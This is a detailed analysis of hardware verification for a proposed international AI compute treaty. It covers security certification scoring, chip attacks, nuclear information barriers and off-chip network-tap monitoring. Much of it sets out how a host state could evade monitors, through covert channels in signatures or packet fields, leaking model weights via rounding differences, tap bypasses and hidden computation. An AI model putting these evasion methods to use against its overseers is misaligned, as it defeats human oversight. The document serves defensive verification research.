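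The evaluators add up both columns for each attack they find. A higher total means a harder attack, so the product's rating depends on the attack with the lowest total. If that attack scores 16 to 20 points, the product resists only attackers with basic attack potential. It resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential from 21 points, moderate potential from 25 and high potential from 31. To pass AVA_VAN.5, a product must have no practical attack that scores below 31.

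Common Criteria attack scores give more information about an attacker's effort than FIPS levels do. Evaluators normally test smartcard chips against fault injection and side-channel attacks, and have to consider how the attacks might work together. They also usually have design information that an outsider would need months to work out. The scores still involve judgement, because laboratories have to decide who counts as an expert and how long an attack would take someone else.

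### Worked example: scoring Tarnovsky's attack

Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip illustrates how the points work. The scores below are unofficial and are based on three assumptions: he ruined between 30 and 99 chips during development, repeating the attack still takes an expert, and an ion-beam machine counts as bespoke equipment.

| Factor | What the attack took | Identification | Exploitation |
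|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six to nine months, then six or seven hours per chip | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | One expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 30 to 99 chips, then fewer than 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | Ion beam and probing needles | 5 | 6 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not scored |
| Total | | 17 | 13 |

The total is 17 + 13 = 30 points, one short of the threshold for AVA_VAN.5, the highest level. On these assumptions, the chip would fail at that level but would resist a moderate attacker.

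Small changes to the assumptions alter the result. If Tarnovsky had ruined more than 100 chips, the total would be 31 and the chip would pass. If a competent technician could repeat the attack from his instructions, the total would be 28. Before his talk, BSI had certified several smartcard chips from the same SLE 66PE family against the strongest attacker in the version of Common Criteria then in use. Those certifications were compatible with Infineon's reply that it had known such an attack was possible, because a product can pass even when evaluators know how to break it, provided that breaking it takes enough points.

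The points also can't be converted into money. Six months of work gets the same five points for time as six weeks. An attack that takes seven hours per chip gets the same three points for repetition as one that takes two hours, although the difference would be very large over thousands of chips.

### Outside the boundary

Both certificates cover only the part the maker chose to have tested. If that part is a security chip on an accelerator's circuit board, the certificate covers the device key inside the chip but not the meters on the accelerator or the wires that carry their readings to the chip.

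The maker's assumptions also limit the result in Common Criteria. The European profile for cryptographic modules used in electronic signature services (EN 419221-5) requires AVA_VAN.5, the highest attacker rating, but assumes the customer keeps the module in a protected place where only authorised people can reach it. The evaluation therefore relies on the owner to stop physical attacks. Smartcard evaluations do not make this assumption, because anyone can carry a card away. Two products with the same AVA_VAN rating can therefore differ greatly in physical security.

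### Planted flaws and later discoveries

Both systems are weak against a dishonest maker. The maker writes the documents and supplies the samples, and the certificate applies to every unit of the same version. A laboratory would not see a trojan that the maker or its foundry added only to units the laboratory did not receive. Common Criteria evaluators do inspect the sites where companies develop and produce smartcard chips. They mainly check that the company protects its designs and products from theft and interference, so the inspections work less well if the company itself is the attacker. The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 has a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation, but FIPS 140-3 does not yet use that edition.

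One approved method had a suspected backdoor. NIST's approved random number generators included Dual_EC_DRBG from 2006, so validated modules could use it. In 2013 news organisations reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had probably built a backdoor into it. NIST then advised against using it and later withdrew it. Conformance tests could not have revealed the weakness, because a module that followed the specification exactly would have had it.

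Certificates also cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) described a flaw in how an Infineon software library generated RSA keys, which let an attacker calculate some private keys from the public ones without touching the device. The library was in products with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates, and the paper estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

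*EUCLEAK*, published in 2024 by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab, offers an even closer parallel to a verification block. Roche opened a YubiKey, a small device that signs login requests, and measured the electromagnetic emissions of its Infineon security chip. A few minutes of measurements were enough to recover a secret signing key. The equipment cost about €11,000. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels, which included side-channel testing by specialists.

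If a vulnerability is discovered in a certified module, CMVP can revoke the certificate, and its manual has a separate process for recertifying the module after the vulnerability has been fixed. But neither step repairs devices already in use, and a certificate doesn't rule out a vulnerability that its discoverer has kept secret.

### Attackers above the top rating

FIPS 140-3 has no level above 4, and Common Criteria does not distinguish between attacks that score more than 31 points. Consider an attack that takes experts in several fields more than a month to develop, with several kinds of bespoke machine and 30 to 99 sample chips. It would score 21 points for identification:

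5 + 7 + 2 + 7 = 21

If repeating it on one more chip took another month and the same people and machines, exploitation would add 22 points:

8 + 6 + 8 = 22

This attack would score 43 points, far above the threshold for AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators could therefore know that it works and still give the product the highest rating, even though a state laboratory could have everything needed to carry it out.

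## Which certification level would be enough for a treaty?

No existing level would be enough by itself. A verification block with Level 4 physical security under FIPS 140-3 and an AVA_VAN.5 rating under Common Criteria, the highest each system offers, would give the counterpart good evidence that the device key is hard to steal, but little evidence about the accelerator's meters, work that never passes through the block, or what happens if the host state openly leaves the treaty. The host state would not know whether the block was spying on it.

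| Threat | FIPS 140-3, Levels 3 and 4 | AVA_VAN.5 | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft | A strong enclosure and erasure of keys; Level 4 adds an intrusion-detecting envelope and fault defences | Evaluators found no practical attack below 31 points | What the cheapest attack would cost a state laboratory |
| Altered logic | Protection only for circuits inside the certified boundary | Resistance only for the product the maker submitted | That a state can't change the meters and keep the accelerator working |
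| Bypass of the block | Nothing | Nothing, unless the maker's security target includes it | That all relevant work passes through the block |
| Trojans | Nothing about changes the maker hides | Site inspections, which mainly help an honest maker | That chips in service match a design both states have checked |
| Covert tampering at scale | Tampering leaves signs, but nobody measures how often inspectors notice | Points for repeating an attack on one more device | The cost per chip over thousands of chips, and the share that inspectors recognise |
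| Open breakout | The block erases its keys, but the accelerator still runs | Nothing, unless the security target includes it | That the accelerator stops for good before the attacker gets past the block |
| Backdoors against the host | Nothing about functions the maker hides | Design review, by a laboratory the host may not trust | That the block sends only the agreed report |

### Why the gaps matter

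Both certificates are most useful against key theft, but a treaty could undermine the Common Criteria rating. Petrie and Aarne want to make the block's design public, and up to 14 points of an attack's score can come from the design's secrecy. If the easiest attack on a secret design scored 31 points, 14 of them from secrecy, publication would cut the score to 17. The block would then resist only an attacker with basic potential, so the parties would need a rating for the published design.

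The maker could have the whole accelerator certified instead of only the block, but the laboratory would then have to examine billions of transistors in a design the maker wants to keep secret. Even then, certification would not show how the host state has connected its machines, so it could not rule out a bypass.

O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, so taking hardware apart in bulk is evidently practical. They suggest pairing components, which neither certificate requires. Each part would check the identities of the parts around it and stop working in a new combination.

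Both systems depend heavily on the maker's honesty about trojans and backdoors, and they could easily miss a hidden function that never runs during the tests.

Certificates do not provide the detection rates that a treaty party needs to plan inspections for covert tampering at scale. A FIPS laboratory can confirm that drilling leaves a visible hole, but it does not measure how often a tired inspector in a large data centre would notice a well-repaired hole.

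### Whose laboratory?

Government bodies issue both kinds of certificate, and a rival state may not trust them. More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but China is not among them. The agreement normally covers ratings only up to EAL2, which includes only AVA_VAN.2, although European countries have a separate arrangement for higher ratings. Since friendly governments do not automatically accept one another's AVA_VAN.5 results, a rival has even less reason to accept them.

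Suspicions about past security standards make a design harder to accept. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their FlexHEG series, recall speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The unexplained tables that aroused suspicion in DES turned out to strengthen it against one kind of attack, but outsiders could not tell at the time. Aarne and Petrie expect deliberate weaknesses to be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure, because hardware security is a less established science than cryptography. They want designers to justify each choice to experts from the other side, and think some states may accept only a design the parties develop together from scratch.

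Under one proposal, finished blocks would be tested by an international body, several member states, or both, rather than by the manufacturer. Each production line would send its chips to randomly chosen laboratories, and independent researchers could obtain random samples to attack.

A state would probably still trust its own laboratory most. Letting each state rely on its own laboratory could work, because the two states fear different flaws. The counterpart's laboratory has a strong reason to report any way for the host to cheat, as the host's laboratory does to report any backdoor. But each might not report a flaw that its own government could use, so both laboratories would need to approve the block.

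### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms control has had this two-sided problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but fully measuring its radiation would reveal design secrets. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which are devices that measure the radiation, keep the data inside and display only a pass or a fail.

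Both the inspecting and host parties must trust the device. Tolk (2007), in slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the two tasks this creates. Authentication means verifying that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to falsify the results. Certification, which is unrelated to a FIPS certificate, is the host's own check that the equipment won't reveal secrets. The UK Government likewise wants both parties to approve any equipment they use.

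The two tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the machine. Inspectors may want to take it away after a measurement to examine it, but the host may refuse because it could still hold secret data. If the host builds and keeps the machine, inspectors have little reason to trust its results. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser warns that a host in that position "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Kütt and Glaser concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that no system had satisfied both sides after thirty years of research.

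The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, tried to build that trust through joint design. It was the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In 2009 the partners built a prototype in each country from one agreed design, according to the UK Government (2012). The first version detected cobalt-60, a substitute for weapon material. A later one checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. It used commercially available parts, including a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams.

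Norway and the United Kingdom tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and, after improvements, on standard samples in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but using it in a host's building raised other problems. In a 2010 exercise, British staff played the host, a fictional nuclear-armed state, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The two countries' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports that the inspectors then questioned whether the host could "spoof" the measurement, and left without a suitable inspection strategy. The two governments concluded that both parties must consider the equipment's security from deployment to retrieval.

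Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States were still studying the issue in June 2022, when they held a demonstration at an American nuclear weapons plant. They looked at how the host's certification procedures affect inspectors' ability to authenticate the data.

### A processor simple enough to trust

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics so simple that neither side could hide anything in them. They built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor, in an Apple IIe home computer. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and other engineers have photographed the chip and reproduced its circuit transistor by transistor. It is too weak to run elaborate hidden software. Its designers are also unlikely to have planted a backdoor to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined.

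The prototype records an object's gamma radiation, sorts it into twelve energy ranges and compares the result with a recording from a trusted reference object. This takes two to three minutes. The spectrum it produced was essentially identical to one from a modern detector. Inspectors would still have to authenticate some newer parts, including the circuit cards that connect the detector, although Kütt and Glaser published their designs for those cards.

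Their approach is much harder to apply to an accelerator. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. Its NVLink connections can carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, while a 6502 running at the Apple's speed can read at most about a million. A very simple processor could sign occasional meter readings but could not inspect the traffic itself, so the parties would still have to trust the meters on the accelerator.

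Simplicity also makes secrets harder to protect. The 6502's features are about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope and reach with a needle. That matters less in a warhead inspection, where inspectors can watch the machine during a measurement that lasts a few minutes. A verification block would spend years in the host's building with a device key inside. A 1970s chip is simple enough for the parties to understand, but they would also want one that is difficult to probe.

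The parties also cannot use accelerators that predate the idea of a treaty. Manufacturers and governments have known about proposals for on-chip verification for several years, so buying an older accelerator would provide much weaker reassurance than buying a processor from the 1970s.

### How much security is enough?

Researchers have proposed different standards for deciding when a block is secure enough. Ansari would require that cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than complying. For states, he would require only that tampering leave evidence, as in IAEA verification. Petrie and Aarne want the cost of circumvention to outweigh the benefits "for most actors in most circumstances". O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against FIPS-inspired standards for AI hardware, which could resemble Levels 3 and 4 with added requirements for side channels and high-performance chips.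 They propose this as a research topic, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

All of these could deter a covert adversary if the chance of discovery is high enough. Let *G* be what the host gains if nobody discovers the cheating, *L* what it loses if the counterpart does, *C* the cost of the attack and *p* the chance of discovery. If discovery also wipes out the gain, cheating does not pay on average when:

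*p* > (*G* − *C*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Suppose an attack costs $1 billion, and the gain and the loss are both $10 billion. The chance of discovery has to exceed 45% to deter it. If the gain is $1 trillion and the other figures stay the same, the chance has to exceed 98.9%. If 5% of chips are altered and inspectors recognise every altered chip, that raises the number of inspections needed from 12 to 89. That is still manageable, but no number of inspections would be enough if the attack left no mark.

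A standard based on evidence of tampering is not really separate from one based on whether tampering is worthwhile for a state. Evidence deters a state only through the chance of discovery and the consequences of being caught. An audit could measure the chance of discovery, but the consequences depend on what the other party to the treaty is willing to do.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for Petrie and Aarne's standard. They write that it raised the cost of secret violations through impromptu inspections, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining it. The case is better evidence that a state may violate a treaty when it expects to escape discovery.

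Ansari's standard is not enough against an overt adversary, because evidence of tampering would only confirm what the host state has already announced. The cost standard can still work if sanctions or other retaliation would be severe, or if the hardware disables itself before the host can use it freely. An audit would help only if its rules went beyond FIPS and required the hardware to disable itself. O'Gara and colleagues mention that it could do so by deleting the calibration data that a chip needs to communicate.

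The hardest case is one in which a single undetected breach decides the outcome. Extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and Aarne and Petrie add that a few could be enough to fine-tune a model in forbidden ways. If the host alters one accelerator out of 100,000, inspectors who examine 60 have a 0.06% chance of picking it. Tamper evidence is then almost useless, because inspectors are unlikely to see it. The cost standard requires the first successful attack to cost more than the model is worth, and an audit could establish that only by giving the attackers it hires a budget comparable to the model's value.

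Late discovery causes a similar failure. A $10 billion penalty will not deter a host that keeps a $1 trillion advantage after the counterpart catches it, even if discovery is certain.

Negotiators can partly avoid these cases through the rules they choose. Breaking a limit on very large training runs usually takes thousands of accelerators, so inspectors have many chances to find one. A rule that a dangerous model must never leave a data centre can be broken through a single chip, so the same hardware might be adequate for the first rule but not the second.

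### What SL5 asks of an accelerator

The SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, assumes an attacker on the scale that a treaty would face. It describes operations comparable to the work of 1,000 people over years, with budgets of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of published research. The draft is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

SL5 has detailed requirements for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. Each must:

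- keep its keys in a protected store that the server cannot read;
- block the server from memory that holds sensitive data;
- encrypt its links to other accelerators;
- attest to its firmware and refuse any code without a valid signature;
- have tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores.

The last requirement covers much more of the chip than a certificate for a small security circuit would. But SL5 leaves the choice of protection to each organisation's risk assessment and sets no minimum cost of attack. Before accepting a delivery, the organisation has to test a sample of the accelerators for memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned code, but these tests do not include an attempt to open the chip.

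SL5 also sets no FIPS level for the accelerator itself. It requires Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and sites must use at least two of these devices in series, from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the attacker they describe, or whether organisations need encryptors that the NSA has certified for classified information. They are also unsure whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

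SL5 would not transfer directly to a treaty, because it protects an owner from outsiders and disloyal staff. Its access controls and two-person rule keep attackers away from the machines, but under a treaty the host state controls the building and its staff. SL5 also lets the organisation's own security officer approve the facility, which would give the other parties little assurance. An SL5 network has no outside connections, so the parties would need to agree on a way to get the block's reports out.

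An SL5 accelerator could still be a better starting point than current products, because anything that keeps an intruder from opening a chip also hinders its owner. The other party to the treaty would need separate evidence that the protection works against an owner who has years to prepare an attack.

### Tests for a treaty

An evaluation strong enough for a treaty would have to supply the evidence that the last column of the table lists as missing. Parts of this evaluation would be new. Ansari describes an audit framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Each of the following tests addresses one gap in the evidence.

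1. **Key theft.** Teams from both states attack production blocks with the full design documents and the equipment of a national laboratory, including tools for measuring side channels. They report the time, money and ruined chips needed for the first key and for each one after it. A score that only shows the attack is above 31 points would not be enough.

2. **Altered logic.** The teams try to make the meters undercount on the accelerator model that the treaty covers. They record how many chips survive and whether those chips can still run at full speed for months. Results from an older or simpler chip would not settle this.

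3. **Bypass of the block.** One team receives a small cluster, controls everything outside the blocks and tries to train a model that does not appear in the reports. The parties compare the computation it actually used with the amount reported. They repeat the test for each approved way of connecting the machines, because a new layout may create a new path.

4. **Trojans.** Inspectors compare random chips with the published design, taking some from the factory and others from the host's data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 altered ones, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. To find out whether they would recognise it, the parties also plant changes in some samples without telling the inspectors which.

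5. **Covert tampering at scale.** The attackers repeat their best method on perhaps 100 accelerators, which would show whether practice lowers the cost per chip. The parties then use those accelerators in a blind test of the inspectors, who get only the tools and time they would have on a real visit.

6. **Open breakout.** A team that has no need to hide tries to free accelerators from their blocks, with the power on and off. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would remain usable, the parties need to attack 299 accelerators and see every one fail. At an assumed $30,000 each, this would destroy about $9 million of hardware. The result would apply only to the methods the team tried, so the parties would have to repeat the test when someone found a new one.

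7. **Backdoors against the host.** The host's engineers study random blocks that will never enter service, and they pass every report from working blocks through their own computer before it leaves the site. They also check the signatures, since many signature methods use a random number in which a dishonest block could hide secret data. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, discovered this problem in the late 1970s while studying a scheme to verify limits on American and Soviet missiles. The parties could choose a method that allows only one valid signature for each report, which would leave no room in the signature for a hidden message.

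## Can verification work if neither side trusts the other's chips?

Because neither state can trust a verification block on the accelerator, some researchers propose moving verification off the chip. Each state would rely only on electronics from its own suppliers, and the two sets of devices would check each other.

The main source for this idea is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The draft describes a proposal and invites corrections.

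### Has any chip satisfied both sides?

Cankaya advises researchers to stop prioritizing general-purpose chips that two rival states could both trust, for two reasons. Hardware trojans are difficult to rule out, and nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties trust but have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

The historical claim holds up, within limits. Kütt and Glaser reached much the same conclusion in 2019 about devices for inspecting warheads. But their evidence comes mostly from research prototypes and does not show that two governments negotiated over a particular chip design and rejected it, although some retellings imply that they did.

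Governments have also accepted machines for narrower tasks. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors X-rayed containers leaving a Soviet missile factory to check for banned missiles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits a hardware check of this kind with making the treaty succeed. An accelerator is far harder to check than an X-ray machine because imaging its circuits destroys it. Harack and colleagues also say there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

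### From network traffic to a verdict

Cankaya's system treats the accelerators as untrusted and records what goes in and out of them. The host groups them into pods of perhaps a few hundred, connected to the outside only through monitored links. Each link has a network tap, which copies passing traffic. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators.

The recording runs all the time:

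1. A user's request enters the pod, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. The tap sees both, mixed in with file transfers and other traffic.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original. The tap's circuit is fixed and does not interpret what it records.
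3. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the counterpart. They commit the host to its records, because any traffic it invented later would have a different hash. The traffic itself stays in the data centre.
4. The host calculates the same hashes from its own copy, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic with a manifest, a list of what it claims each part contains.

The audit can come much later:

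1. The counterpart picks some hashes at random and sends its list to an isolated facility inside the host's data centre. The list travels through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The host supplies the matching traffic and everything needed to repeat the work, including the model's weights, the software versions and the number of requests the accelerators processed together.
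3. Three small computer clusters check the traffic against the hashes and run the model again. The host trusts one cluster, the counterpart another and a third party the last.
4. Each cluster also checks the work against the treaty, for example whether the model was on an approved list. A result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes they checked.

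If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the host may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate when the clusters disagree. The counterpart could make its cluster disagree on purpose to leak one bit of information each time, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a limit for such faults.

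The counterpart can repeat the work on an accelerator it doesn't trust. A simple device that it does trust can send the inputs to the accelerator, withhold the host's claimed answer, and then compare that answer with the accelerator's output. A sabotaged accelerator could not fake a match without access to the claimed answer. Because the host supplies the inputs, the auditors would also have to make sure it had not hidden the answer in them.

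### Who has to trust which device?

| Device | Who relies on it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | The counterpart | The host sees a copy of everything the tap sends |
| Gateway that passes the hashes on | The host | The tap gets a copy back and checks that the hashes are unchanged |
| Each audit cluster | The party that trusts it | The other clusters must agree before a result leaves |
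| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect them |
| Accelerators | Neither | Taps record their traffic, and auditors repeat some of the work |

The host needs the gateway because a dishonest tap could hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. The gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes on in batches or at random times.

The optical parts are the only ones both states need to trust. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that they divide a beam of light into two copies. It contains no logic that could hide a trojan. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or take it to a laboratory and install another in its place.

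The design still depends heavily on guards, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that fully reveals tampering by a highly capable state. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, how the taps are wired and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would occasionally check the optical parts, sensors and seals. Moved cables and swapped boxes are much easier to spot than altered transistors, but the host would have to admit the guards and inspectors to every site the treaty covers.

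### Other proposals

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an earlier design that concentrates on the recording stage. Gateways would record traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, and would also rewrite some of it. The sender of a network packet can freely fill in some fields, such as port numbers, so the host could use them to send hidden messages. The gateways would replace these values with random ones that both states help to generate, and would release packets on a fixed schedule. The paper leaves it to others to work out how to rerun the computations and guard the building.

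The "Glass Perimeter", named after the optical splitters, is a simplified account of the MIRI system for general readers. It describes the taps as hashing one answer at a time and suggests that a neutral party's computer could judge apparent violations. The Oxford paper, the MIRI draft and the Glass Perimeter all come from the same line of work, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the system would work.

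*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, proposing six largely independent layers of verification. These include security features in the accelerators, monitoring devices such as network taps, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A host that defeated the taps could still be exposed by its own staff.

The proposals also differ on where the audit should happen. Harack and colleagues would use a jointly controlled data centre in neutral territory, while Cankaya prefers to keep confidential data inside the host's facility. The host would worry more about theft of its models at a neutral site, and the counterpart would worry more about interference with its equipment in the host's building.

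### What has anyone built or measured?

No one appears to have published a prototype of the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software, where it handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as many. Specialised hardware should close much of that gap, since other researchers have built a device that rewrites traffic at the speed of such a link. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration gateway.

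Storage looks affordable. By one estimate, the host would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year for 100,000 accelerators running at full capacity, and the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. There is no comparable estimate for the combined cost of the taps, guards and audit facility. Cankaya thinks the equipment would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically acceptable.

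Repeating the work exactly is harder than it sounds. Accelerators round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. If auditors tolerate small differences, the host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak would be:

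200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, the host could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, where the host controls every answer the accelerators produce. Cankaya argues that auditors can reproduce answers exactly if the host records details such as how many requests it processed together, and reports reproducing them this way with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The software was a proof of concept and must still become much more efficient.

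Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit facility, because they let the host prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without showing anyone the data. In one published test, a single accelerator took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding.

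### Worked example: what a clean audit rules out

Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If auditors check 3,000 random requests and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the requests broke the rules. Inspectors would use the same sampling formula to look for altered chips, but checking a request takes much less work than dismantling an accelerator.

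However, 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million requests. Suppose the host makes only 1,000 forbidden requests in a day. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the number of requests auditors would have to check is about:

3 × 17,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 51 million

Random audits are therefore good at finding widespread use of a banned model, but poor at finding a few dangerous questions. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing suspicious traffic, if the manifest gave them enough information to recognise it.

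False alarms also matter, and no one has published a rate for them. If one check in 100,000 failed for an innocent technical reason, 10,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm every ten days on average. As with enclosures, the parties would need a way to tell a malfunction from cheating.

### Physical attacks that remain

The host could attack a tap by replacing it with a copy or running a cable around it. A copy would need the tap's signing key, which the host could try to extract with the same fault and side-channel attacks that threaten a verification block. The host could practise on replicas, but on the real system it would have to get past the guards and keep producing hashes that passed later audits.

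If each pod held 300 accelerators and had one monitored link, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 333 taps, few enough that inspectors could examine all of them instead of a sample. But one compromised tap would hide the traffic of 300 accelerators, whereas one stolen device key hides the work of a single chip.

The host could also communicate with its accelerators through an undeclared link, such as a hidden radio or signals on the power cables. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block every such signal, and proposes using filters and jamming to keep the leak below about 1,000 bits a second. At that speed, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a secret programme could still receive roughly 5 million tokens of text a day, at about 17 bits per token. No one has yet demonstrated the proposed jamming on real hardware.

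Hidden computation may be the hardest problem. Taps can't detect work that starts and finishes inside a pod, so the host could run a forbidden job and keep the result there until the host left the treaty. Auditors could compare the recorded work with an estimate of what the accelerators can do. If that estimate were off by 5%, the host could hide the work of 5,000 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000, although it would struggle to combine them for one training run without sending traffic between pods.

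The counterpart could also check for hidden data by filling a pod's memory with random numbers and asking for some of them back. If the host had kept a secret model there, some of the numbers would not fit, and the host would take longer to fetch them from elsewhere. Ordinary server memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state drive takes several thousand. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours. Engineers have done only early tests, and no one appears to have shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

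Both checks depend on the counterpart knowing how fast the accelerators are and how much memory they have. A host that makes its own chips could understate both figures. Moving trust off the accelerator therefore reduces the damage a dishonest chipmaker can do, but does not eliminate it.

Training is harder to monitor than inference, because accelerators in different pods exchange huge amounts of data. The parties would have to treat the whole training cluster as one pod or tap its fastest internal links. Engineers are still studying whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

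Taps are no better than inspections at finding accelerators at a secret site. The other side would still need production records, satellite images, data on electricity use or spies. A verification block on the chip might help, but it could not reveal chips made without one.

### The case for keeping a block on the chip

Supporters of on-chip verification can point to several things a tap cannot do. An on-chip block travels with its accelerator, so it still works after the host moves the chip. It can count operations that never produce traffic outside the pod. It can also enforce limits, for example through operating licences. With taps alone, if the host expels the guards, the evidence stops but the accelerators keep running.

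A block might also require fewer visits to the host's sites, which matters most for military data centres. This advantage is limited, because a treaty that relies on tamper evidence needs inspectors to look for it on site.

A new on-chip block would take years to become widespread, but Harack and colleagues suggest that off-chip devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. They concede that the cost and difficulty of recording traffic on a large scale are unknown.

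| What the agreement does | Stronger approach | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starts soon, with existing accelerators | Off-chip | Engineers can add taps to machines already in use |
| Allows only approved models | Off-chip | Auditors can repeat the work and see which model produced it |
| Caps the computation in a training run | Both together | Meters count work inside a pod, and audits test the meters |
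| Restricts where accelerators can go | On-chip | The block moves with the chip |
| Covers sites closed to foreign guards | On-chip | The block can report without a permanent foreign presence |
| Limits a state even after it withdraws | On-chip | The block can disable the accelerator, if its enclosure holds |

### Using each to check the other

Harack and colleagues suggest running both systems in parallel, so that the host would have to defeat two separate sources of evidence. If the blocks in a pod showed that its accelerators ran at 80% of capacity for a week, but the recorded traffic accounted for only 60%, the difference could be hidden work. If the traffic implied more computation than the meters measured, the counterpart would have reason to suspect the meters. To hide a forbidden job, the host would have to both falsify the meters and keep the job's results out of the recorded traffic.

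The guards who protect the taps would also protect the blocks. They should notice an attacker who opens a server to glitch a chip or takes a chip to a laboratory. But both systems would then depend on the same guards, so a host that bribed or deceived them could weaken both at once.

Combining the systems could also introduce new flaws. For example, auditors can read encrypted traffic inside the data centre only if the host reveals the key. If the accelerators encrypted that traffic with their device keys, every audit would expose the keys their attestations depend on. Harack and colleagues, who raise this problem, suggest generating a separate key for each job, which the host could reveal without exposing the device key.
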